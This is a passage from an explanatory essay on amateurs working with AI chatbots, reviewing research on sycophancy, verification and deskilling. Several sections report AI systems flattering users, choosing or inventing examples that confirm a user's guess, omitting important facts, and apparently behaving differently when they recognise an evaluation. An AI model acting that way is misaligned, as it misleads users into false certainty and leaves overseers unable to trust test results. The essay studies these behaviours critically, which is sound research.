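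*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error. The system caught mistakes at every step by generating several answers and taking a vote. Voting works well against random slips, but it would not have helped Hanne with her app, because every copy of the chatbot would have read the same instruction to divide by four.

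### Why AI is often strongest where checks exist

Checks during training also affect how good the AI is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. For subjective tasks, developers still rely on people's judgements of the replies.

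Jason Wei, an AI researcher, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to complete, but anyone can check the finished grid. Other tasks are harder to verify than to solve, such as Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. He argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks where people agree on what counts as a good answer and a computer can verify many answers quickly and accurately. He therefore predicts that AI will solve those tasks first and that its abilities will be uneven.

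Much of what makes a task suitable for training an AI would also protect amateurs who use one. If Wei is right, amateurs get a weaker assistant in the fields where they are least likely to discover its mistakes.

Evidence from Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) fits this. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, they had 19 models edit documents and then reverse the edits, ten times in a row. A perfect model would have restored the original. The best models at the time lost about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the only one of 52 kinds of document that most of the models preserved almost perfectly. Training on checkable code may explain this, but ordinary training text also contains a great deal of Python.

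In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had AI models rate how feasible it would be to train AI on 17,951 job tasks. Computing and mathematical occupations scored highest. Chief executives and microbiologists scored much lower than they had on earlier measures of exposure to AI, partly because their results are hard to judge or their work is hard to simulate. The ratings estimate what AI could learn, not how well it performs now.

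A more direct test had mixed results. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on mathematics problems with automatic marking. They trained another on open-ended conversation, using a separate model to score its replies by how much people would probably like them. The mathematics training raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 4.3% to 29.9%, but the conversation training raised it to 61.2%. On a mathematics benchmark, the mathematics-trained copy scored 79.8% and the conversation-trained copy scored almost the same, 79.2%, although it had never been trained with an answer key.

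This counts against a strict reading of Wei's argument, because the model became better at checkable problems without a check. It is weaker evidence about fields like speculative physics. An AI judge scored the conversation benchmark by comparing replies, so a higher score doesn't show that the model is better at recognising a false theory.

A field can also have checks that don't cover the amateur's own work. Physics has thousands of problems with known answers that a model can practise on. The model may then do excellent algebra for a theory of dark energy that nobody can test for decades. Hanne could therefore have a strong assistant but no check on the work they produce together.

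A strong enough assistant could partly replace a check. If it makes errors in 1% of steps and the check catches only one error in twenty, thirty steps of work will still end with no uncaught errors 75% of the time. But that calculation covers only errors made along the way, and Hanne's false belief about energy was already in her first message. A more capable chatbot would have helped her with that only if it had told her she was wrong.

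## Why a chatbot's agreement raises confidence without adding knowledge

A chatbot can have the knowledge to correct someone and still not do it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while the ordinary version had no such instruction. All four got 53% to 54% of exam questions right when no user opinion was attached. On other questions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly agreeable one 9%.

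### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation is that people reward agreement when they rate a model's replies. Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants in 2023 and found sycophancy in many kinds of free-form answers. They also found that people often preferred well-written sycophantic replies, and that the models developers train to predict people's preferences often scored such replies higher.

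Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, note that researchers have often repeated this explanation without testing it against the earlier stages of training. Preference training usually comes last, after a model has learned to predict text and to imitate example conversations. Yang and colleagues took three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage and ran three tests of sycophancy on every copy.

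Models that had only learned to predict text already took the user's side on about 72% of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral. After training on example conversations, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

These models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, which developers may train differently. Human approval could also still contribute to the result, since people write and select the example conversations. But the result suggests that developers can't remove sycophancy just by changing how they collect ratings.

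### How often models agree now

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely because the tests measure different things. Naveed and Fain's results for the ordinary and accuracy-first versions of the same model illustrate the range.

| Behaviour | Ordinary version | Accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the user's side on opinions about language technology | 72% | 55% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions without questioning them | 50% | 20% |
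| Gives more positive feedback once the user says she really likes the work (ties excluded) | 95% | 65% |
| Tells both people in the same quarrel that they are not at fault | 25% | 19% |

Accepting assumptions most closely resembles what happened to Hanne, but the test used personal dilemmas and statements of opinion, so the rate for physics could be quite different. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) offers an economic model in which sycophancy varies by topic, depending partly on how firmly the user already holds a belief and how much the AI knows about the subject.

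Asking a chatbot to reconsider doesn't help much. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A chatbot that changes its answer whenever a user expresses doubt will abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. The same paper notes that measured sycophancy depends substantially on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion, and Hanne made an assertion.

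Repeating an opinion can also make a chatbot more likely to agree with it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three small models gave up correct answers more often when the user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when she stated it once. During a month-long project, a user restates the central idea in nearly every message.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems giving personal advice endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

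One could object that all this describes older or smaller models and that newer ones push back, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the model behaved before release, describes a further improvement in September. For that report, one AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour in about 2,100 scenarios and another scored the results. Mythos 5.1 was less prone to excessive praise and agreement than earlier models.

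The same audit separately scored how often a model failed to mention facts that the user would clearly find important, and Anthropic found levels broadly similar to those of its other recent models. This failure hurt Hanne most, and a model could become less effusive and still leave out important facts just as often. Mythos 5.1 was also more often discouraging or dismissive than Mythos 5. If a model criticizes good and bad ideas alike, an amateur learns as little about which ideas are good as if it had praised them all.

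The scores need some caution, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the successor model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit conversations, readings of its internal states suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about how much, or in which direction, this changes the results.

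Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the newest report on another weakness. In an exercise with teams of scientists, Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overrated small variations on existing work. An amateur who thinks she has discovered something wants to know whether it is new, and she usually can't tell for herself.

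Newer models have therefore improved, and their approval probably deserves more weight than it used to. How much more depends on how agreement works as evidence.

### How a rational person can be misled by true examples

Batista and Griffiths consider an unbiased user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Their argument is easiest to follow in a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to discover the rule behind them.

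Suppose she is considering a narrow rule, "even numbers going up by two", and a broad one, "any three even numbers". If the numbers go up to 100, the narrow rule allows 48 sequences and the broad one allows 125,000. The broad rule is true, but she thinks the narrow one is more likely and tells the assistant so.

An assistant that ignored her guess would pick a sequence at random from all those that fit the true rule. She would probably get something like 40-6-18, which the narrow rule forbids, and she would drop that rule at once. Batista and Griffiths show that with enough examples chosen this way, a rational user settles on the truth, provided it is among the possibilities she is considering.

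A sycophantic assistant picks a sequence to fit her guess, such as 8-10-12, and would pick a similar one whichever rule was true. She mistakenly assumes that the assistant drew the sequence at random from those that fit the true rule. From that assumption, she correctly calculates that it had a 1 in 48 chance of turning up under her narrow rule and a 1 in 125,000 chance under the broad one, so it looks about 2,600 times more likely if she is right.

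Now suppose that a hundred players each consider the narrow rule 60% likely. Sixty of them name the narrow rule and forty name the broad one, and each gets examples to match. The sixty become almost certain of the narrow rule, and the forty almost certain of the broad one. Averaged over all hundred players, belief in the narrow rule is still 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

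Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew at the start, and d₁ is the example the assistant chose to fit her guess. The left side is the average belief in h after the example, and the right side is the belief before it. Nearly everyone in the group is now sure, although the group has learned nothing.

The assistant said nothing false, since 8-10-12 does fit the broad rule. The problem was entirely its choice of example. People make a milder version of this mistake without help, because they tend to test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. Someone who searches the web for the health risks of caffeine, for example, will mostly find risks. A search engine can only select from what people have already written, but a chatbot can produce a new supporting example for almost anything.

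### The experiment with three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people, who played the game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, players saw a sequence, stated the rule they had in mind and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2-4-6. The chatbot supplied the others, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

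| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise the player's thinking but not which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate for the default chatbot, so praise by itself doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Players with the default chatbot did worst because it chose examples much as the deliberately confirming chatbot did, even though no one had asked it to.

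The random list stands in for feedback from the world, because nobody had adjusted it to what the player believed, just as nobody had adjusted the restaurant bill to Hanne's plan of dividing by four. It even worked better than sequences chosen to prove the player wrong, possibly because a targeted counterexample refutes only the current guess. In the researchers' example, the reply to "increases by 2" is 2-8-14, which still goes up in equal steps, so the player can move to a guess that is nearly as narrow. A random sequence would probably rule out both guesses at once.

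Most of the difference in confidence came from the random group, whose confidence fell by more than 50 points, while the default chatbot made people only slightly surer. About 70% of the random group still hadn't found the rule. They had mainly learned that they didn't know it, which improved their calibration.

Chance could explain some of the smaller differences in the table. For instance, the confirming and contradicting groups did not differ reliably in how many people found the rule. But the gap between the random list and the default chatbot is far too large for chance to explain.

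Uneven dropout is a bigger concern. In the random group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and the players who left may have been the frustrated ones. If a similar share gave no final answer and all those players would have failed, the random group's discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

The game is also abstract, and the median player spent about five minutes on the whole study. People may hold on more firmly to a theory they care about, or examine it more carefully.

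Unlike Wason's participants, the players also couldn't test their own sequences. Someone who suspected that the numbers had to go up by two could not propose 2-8-20 and ask whether it fitted the rule. All the players' evidence came through the chatbot. Their situation was much more like Hanne's month with dark energy than her ten days with the app, where she could enter a bill whenever she liked.

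### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

The rational user in this argument doesn't know that the assistant is choosing examples to suit her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, simulates what happens if she does know, and if the chatbot may only tell the truth. The simulated user wants to find out which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and at first gives each a 50% chance. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

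1. The user names one of the claims. The surer she is of a claim, the more likely she is to name it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the claim she has just named, even if it has to make it up.
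4. The user revises her belief as probability theory requires, and the next round begins.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. In the other half, the user became just as sure of the true claim. A fully sycophantic chatbot gives the user no information about the world, so she becomes certain of whichever claim she happened to favour early on.

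Even one sycophantic reply in ten made false certainty significantly more common. A chatbot that invented facts at random did less damage at every level than a sycophantic one, because its inventions didn't reinforce the user's opinion.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped, but false certainty still became more common as sycophancy increased. This is because, in the model, an impartial chatbot would give a user who states the false claim a supporting fact 40% of the time, while a selective one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the claim, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she states the true claim, the selective chatbot can support her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). The true claim therefore still gets more support than the false one, an advantage that disappears when the chatbot can invent facts.

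In a further simulation, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was. She became falsely certain much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so consistent that she noticed it and stopped relying on the replies.

Combining the two remedies did not eliminate the problem either. The truthful but selective chatbot misled a forewarned user more than the one that made things up, probably because facts leave fewer signs of bias. Suspicion doesn't always protect real users. Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, carried on even after he began to suspect his chatbot of flattery.

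The simulation can't show how common such cases are. Chandra and colleagues use a benchmark called SycEval to estimate that 50% to 70% of real replies are sycophantic. SycEval counted any change of answer under pressure as sycophantic, including changes from wrong to right. According to Batista and Griffiths, it found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* adds that SycEval varied the timing and strength of the user's objections together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

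The simulated user also gets all her information from the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues regard her as an upper limit on how well a real person could resist being misled, since she reasons perfectly. But a real person may be harder to mislead in some ways, because she might get bored, ignore the replies or mention the theory to a friend who dismisses it.

### What a failed test does to the odds

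The simulation leaves out checks, but they are easy to add. In the model, a supporting fact has a 60% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so each agreeing reply multiplies the user's odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Twelve such replies would raise even odds to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. Hanne's rise from 30% to 90% would take about eight replies.

Now suppose, using invented figures, that true theories pass a test 95% of the time and false ones pass it 5% of the time. A failure is 19 times as likely if the theory is false, so each failure divides the odds that the theory is true by 19.

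| Stage | Odds that the theory is true | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After twelve agreeing replies | 130 to 1 | 99% |
| After one failed test | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| After two failed tests | 0.36 to 1 | 26% |

One failed test cancels the effect of about seven agreeing replies. If someone gets five such replies a day and can run a new test every evening, her confidence in a false theory will fall on most days. If her first test is ten years away, nothing offsets the replies until then, even though she reasons in the same way and uses the same chatbot.

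The test has to be one that a false theory would probably fail. If false theories passed it 90% of the time, a failure would only halve her odds, and they would still be 65 to 1. She also has to accept the failure, because if the chatbot persuades her that the test was flawed, her odds will stay where they were.

The user in this example mistakenly treats the twelve replies as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the chatbot approves of 90% of true theories and 60% of false ones. Its first approval justifies multiplying the odds that her theory is true by 1.5, which raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. The next eleven approvals come from the same model reading the same conversation, so they mostly repeat the first judgement. She should still be roughly 60% confident, but counting each reply separately has made her 99% confident.

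This also answers the objection about newer models more clearly. If a better chatbot approved of only 30% of false theories, its approval would triple the odds, and 75% confidence would be reasonable. Far fewer people with false theories would hear that they were right. But any who did, and counted twelve approvals as separate evidence, would put the odds that their theory was right at more than 500,000 to 1. A more discerning chatbot's first approval is stronger evidence, so counting its repeated approvals as new evidence produces a larger error.

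### How real people respond to agreement

Few people calculate odds this way, but Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made users more confident. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary of the study, people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain, and they rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and better than average.

The effect on self-image could matter more to an amateur than the effect on any one belief. Hanne's low opinion of her physics gave her a reason to ask someone else. If the conversations raised that opinion, she would be less likely to look for a check.

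The participants also thought the sycophantic replies were better, and they were more willing to use the AI again. Cheng and colleagues found something similar for personal conflicts, where people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were more convinced they were in the right and rated the AI as less biased.

Naveed and Fain's experiments give weaker support. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their ratings in about 37% of the discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between versions, so talking an opinion through may be enough to make people surer of it.

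One result suggested that disagreement lowers confidence. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. But it also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly agreeable version, and the overall difference between the four versions was no longer clearly significant after correction for the number of tests.

These results are compatible with the three-number experiment because the tasks were so different. A four-day week is a matter of opinion, and most people have heard arguments on both sides before they ask a chatbot about it. The number game had a right answer, and all the evidence came from the chatbot. The case that agreement creates false confidence is therefore strongest where the user depends on the chatbot for evidence, as amateurs in unfamiliar fields often do.

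Naveed and Fain's clearest result was that people approved less of the accuracy-first version, rating it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. It was instructed to stay respectful, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone. Either way, an amateur who chooses a chatbot by how much she likes it may well end up with one that corrects her less.

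In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to each email, compared with about 9 for the ordinary version. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Other researchers have found that sycophantic help misled novices in a technical task. The participants here were hardly amateurs, since most adults can already tell whether a complaint about headphones makes sense, so they could ignore bad advice.

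## What amateurs learn, and fail to learn, from working with AI

Most adults can judge a complaint about headphones because they have read and written plenty of messages like it. Hanne has no such experience with programming or cosmology, but she might gain some by working with the chatbot. If a month of discussing dark energy taught her enough physics to find the mistake on her first page, she could reject the theory herself and would have much less need for a fast outside check.

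### Practice that builds skill

In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that performers in fields such as music differ in skill largely because they have done different amounts of deliberate practice, which is structured activity designed to improve performance. Waters and Gobet describe four features of it. The learner works on a task beyond her present skill, makes a sustained effort to improve, gets fast, thorough and accurate feedback, and thinks about what happened before moving on to something harder. A violinist is practising deliberately when she works through a difficult passage with her teacher, but not when she plays old favourites at a party.

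By this standard, Hanne got hardly any practice from her app. The chatbot did the difficult part, and once the totals were right she had no reason to ask about the faulty line.

Later research suggests that deliberate practice explains less than Ericsson thought. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014) pooled earlier studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. A share of 26% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and 1% to 0.1.

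Poor measurement explains some of the remaining variation in performance, but *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, 2016) argues that practice would still explain much less than half of the total under a wide range of assumptions about measurement error. Defenders of Ericsson's view object that the pooled studies counted many activities that don't meet his definition of deliberate practice. Counting only practice that does meet it raises the overall share of variation explained from 14% to at least 29%.

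These figures show that practice is not enough to make someone an expert. Waters and Gobet treat this as separate from the claim that someone can become an expert without practice, which the figures don't show. The tiny share for professions may mean that performance at work is hard to measure, or that people seldom get the kind of feedback at work that a chess player gets from every game.

### Experiments on learning with AI

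Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved results during practice by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

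In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) examined more directly, in a smaller experiment, whether people learn to find errors. They gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that none had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and had not worked significantly faster on the tasks.

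The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because people with the assistant encountered fewer errors. The median programmer ran into one error with AI and three without it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them unaided required learning something about it. By improving the first draft, the assistant removed some of the feedback that would have taught people to debug.

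Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
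| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Hanne's approach, telling the chatbot what was wrong and waiting for a new version, is closest to the last row. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts. All of the participants already knew Python, and more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They were amateurs only at using Trio, and someone like Hanne could not have taken part.

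*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with larger samples. In the first, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems. Those who had used it solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and people with AI could meet that threshold by copying answers, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants.

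A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% and those who hadn't solving 77%, which is probably nearer the real effect. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. These groups had started with similar scores. Some of the drop may reflect annoyance at losing the AI rather than less skill, especially since nobody earned more for a correct answer.

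### When AI helps people learn

The best evidence that AI can help people learn comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead and also wrote better essays without help.

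Most students with AI used it as a tutor, usually asking it to explain concepts, and only 9% simply had it do the work. The AI group's essays were better than the control group's on the day, but this advantage was gone a week later. The students with AI also spent a little more of their time reading and searching and a little less writing.

The two sets of results differ partly because the tasks differed. Contractor and Reyes tested whether students understood established facts, which a chatbot can explain well. In the mathematics and programming experiments, people needed to practise a procedure, and they lose that practice when a chatbot carries it out for them. The undergraduates also knew that they would have to show what they had learned, and their pay depended on it, whereas an amateur with a project usually just wants to finish it.

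What people already know may also affect how much they learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see what was good about a draft and remember it. But another experiment they cite found lasting gains among adults with less education, so experts aren't the only people who can learn from AI.

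People can also change how they use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI that gave complete answers only on request. Some regularly saw a summary of how much help they had asked for and what this implied for their learning. The summary roughly halved the odds that they would ask for an answer and raised their odds of success in a test without AI by about 50%. Offering more points for working with less help had no detectable effect.

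Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or other models that are now well behind the best. A better chatbot can explain more, but it also makes fewer mistakes for the user to notice and can do more of the project without her. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further, because they need even less human involvement than chatbots do. The experiments were also short, often an hour or less, while skill takes months or years to develop. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that companies' records show what people do with AI but not whether they become more capable, so nobody yet knows the effect across the population.

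Hanne would need to get better at judging whether something is right, and there is less research on that. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which AI helped people assess claims while they were using it, but their unassisted accuracy at the start of later sessions did not measurably improve. The same paper cites a study of doctors who examine the bowel for precancerous growths. They found growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the patients could explain some of that fall. The doctors were also losing a skill they already had, while Hanne is more likely never to gain the skill at all.

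### How well people judge their AI-assisted work

An amateur who knows she has learned little can still protect herself by asking someone else. Some people do notice. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some said they had been "lazy". But according to Maier and colleagues, the students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment did not realise that the ordinary chatbot had harmed their results.

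People may take success with AI as evidence of their own ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who used AI to solve logic puzzles got 0.22 more correct answers a minute than they did later on their own, while those who hadn't used it became slightly faster. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a game with AI help finished with about 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for those without. They had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI, yet they still rated their own success higher than the other group rated theirs.

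In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and then estimate how many they had got right. Their second study compared people who used ChatGPT with people who worked alone, and offered everyone a small payment for an accurate estimate.

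| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number correct | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT improved the answers, but people overestimated their results by almost the same amount with it as without it. In the first study, AI users had seemed more overconfident than people without AI, but that comparison relied on an earlier experiment by other researchers, which had not paid participants for accuracy. The second study is the fairer test, and it does not support the idea that using AI makes people more overconfident about a set of problems. Unlike Hanne, however, its participants had no weeks of praise to rely on.

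Their confidence in individual answers didn't help much in telling right answers from wrong ones either. ChatGPT users were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers about 62% of the time, compared with 61% for people working without AI and 50% by chance. People who said they knew more about AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

### Are the least skilled people the most overconfident?

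Many people would explain Hanne's confidence with the Dunning–Kruger effect. The two psychologists it is named after reported in 1999 that poor performers greatly overestimate themselves, while the best slightly underestimate themselves. They argued that people need the same skills to do a task well and to recognise that they have done it badly.

Critics point out that statistics alone can produce this pattern. Suppose everyone, whatever their skill, guesses that they are better than 65% of people. The bottom quarter are better than about 12% on average, so they overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The top quarter are better than about 88% and underestimate themselves by more than 20. The graph looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect even though nobody in this example has more insight into their own ability than anyone else.

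Luck exaggerates the pattern through regression to the mean. Some people end up in the bottom group because they had a bad day, so their estimates look too high even if they judge their usual level correctly.

Fernandes and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a model in which

perceived skill = (θ + b) / σ

- θ is the person's real skill, which the model infers from her score while allowing for luck. It is zero for someone who gets half the problems right.
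- b is the overconfidence that everyone in the group shares.
- σ measures how weakly people's estimates follow their skill. If it is above 1, estimates bunch together, so poor performers overestimate themselves more than good ones do.

In the second study, σ was about 1.5 and b about 0.75 without AI. With those values, someone able to solve 16% of the problems would expect to solve about 44%, while someone able to solve 84% would expect to solve about 87%. Weaker solvers therefore still overestimated themselves more after the researchers allowed for luck. They did so even though participants were paid for accuracy, which is evidence against the suggestion that people misjudge themselves because they have no reason to try.

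With ChatGPT, σ was close to 1, and Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the effect had disappeared. In their first study, the lowest-scoring ChatGPT users overestimated themselves by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring by only 1.7, but in the statistical model, shared overconfidence and chance accounted for this difference. Also, someone who gets 16 out of 20 can overestimate by at most 4.

The model doesn't settle why the effect occurs without AI. It uses a single σ for everyone in a group, so it can't show that poor performers are worse at judging themselves, as the original explanation requires. They may judge themselves as imprecisely as everyone else but score further from the middle. Either way, an amateur's feeling of having done well depends only weakly on having done well, so it can't replace checking the work.

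Sanchez and Dunning studied how confidence changes as people learn, rather than how it varies between people. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants learned tasks such as diagnosing fictional "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases they formed theories full of errors, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Later cases contradicted some of these theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved.

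Hanne's first week working on dark energy resembles the start of this process, but unlike the people diagnosing zombie diseases, she didn't keep getting new cases that could contradict her theories.

### Talking like a specialist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, and interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its specialists do. People usually gain interactional expertise through years of conversation with specialists. Collins studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing their research. In a 2006 test, he and one of the physicists answered the same questions, and other physicists in the field couldn't tell which answers were his.

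With a chatbot's help, an amateur can write in a field's vocabulary without gaining either interactional or contributory expertise. Hanne's forty pages use the vocabulary of cosmology, but if a cosmologist questioned her in person, she couldn't keep up the conversation for long. Collins could talk with physicists from his own knowledge, and years of doing so had also taught him which claims they would find absurd.

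A more serious objection is that chatbots now supply much more than language. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year university students how to increase sales at a university shop. Students with neither ChatGPT nor special training averaged 2.09 on a five-point scale, and access to ChatGPT raised marks by 0.86. It also brought students' proposals closer to those of three experts. About half the improvement in marks remained after the researchers allowed for features such as the number of ideas and the coherence of the text, which suggests that the advice itself was better. Hanne's chatbot likewise produced a working app, not just convincing talk about programming.

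This objection refutes the idea that AI-assisted work is only imitation, but it doesn't show that the students could tell good advice from bad. On its own, ChatGPT made them no more likely to explain why a proposal should work or to say what would prove it wrong. A short training exercise made them more likely to do both, and trained students still applied it when they also had ChatGPT. The training didn't raise their marks, however, because the markers preferred conventional answers. No one tested whether the proposals increased the shop's sales.

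### When the author is the only filter

An amateur can therefore produce expert-level work without becoming able to judge it. How much this matters depends on what else can reject the work. Suppose a project contains 100 errors, a check catches a share c of them, and the author then notices a share s of the rest. The number that survive is

100 × (1 − c) × (1 − s)

With a good check (c = 0.95), five of 100 errors remain if the author notices none, and 2.5 remain on average if she has learned enough to notice half. With a poor check (c = 0.05), the same learning reduces the number from 95 to 47.5. Failing to learn therefore leaves 2.5 more errors in the first case and 47.5 more in the second. The calculation assumes that she is equally good at spotting all kinds of error, which is generous to an amateur.

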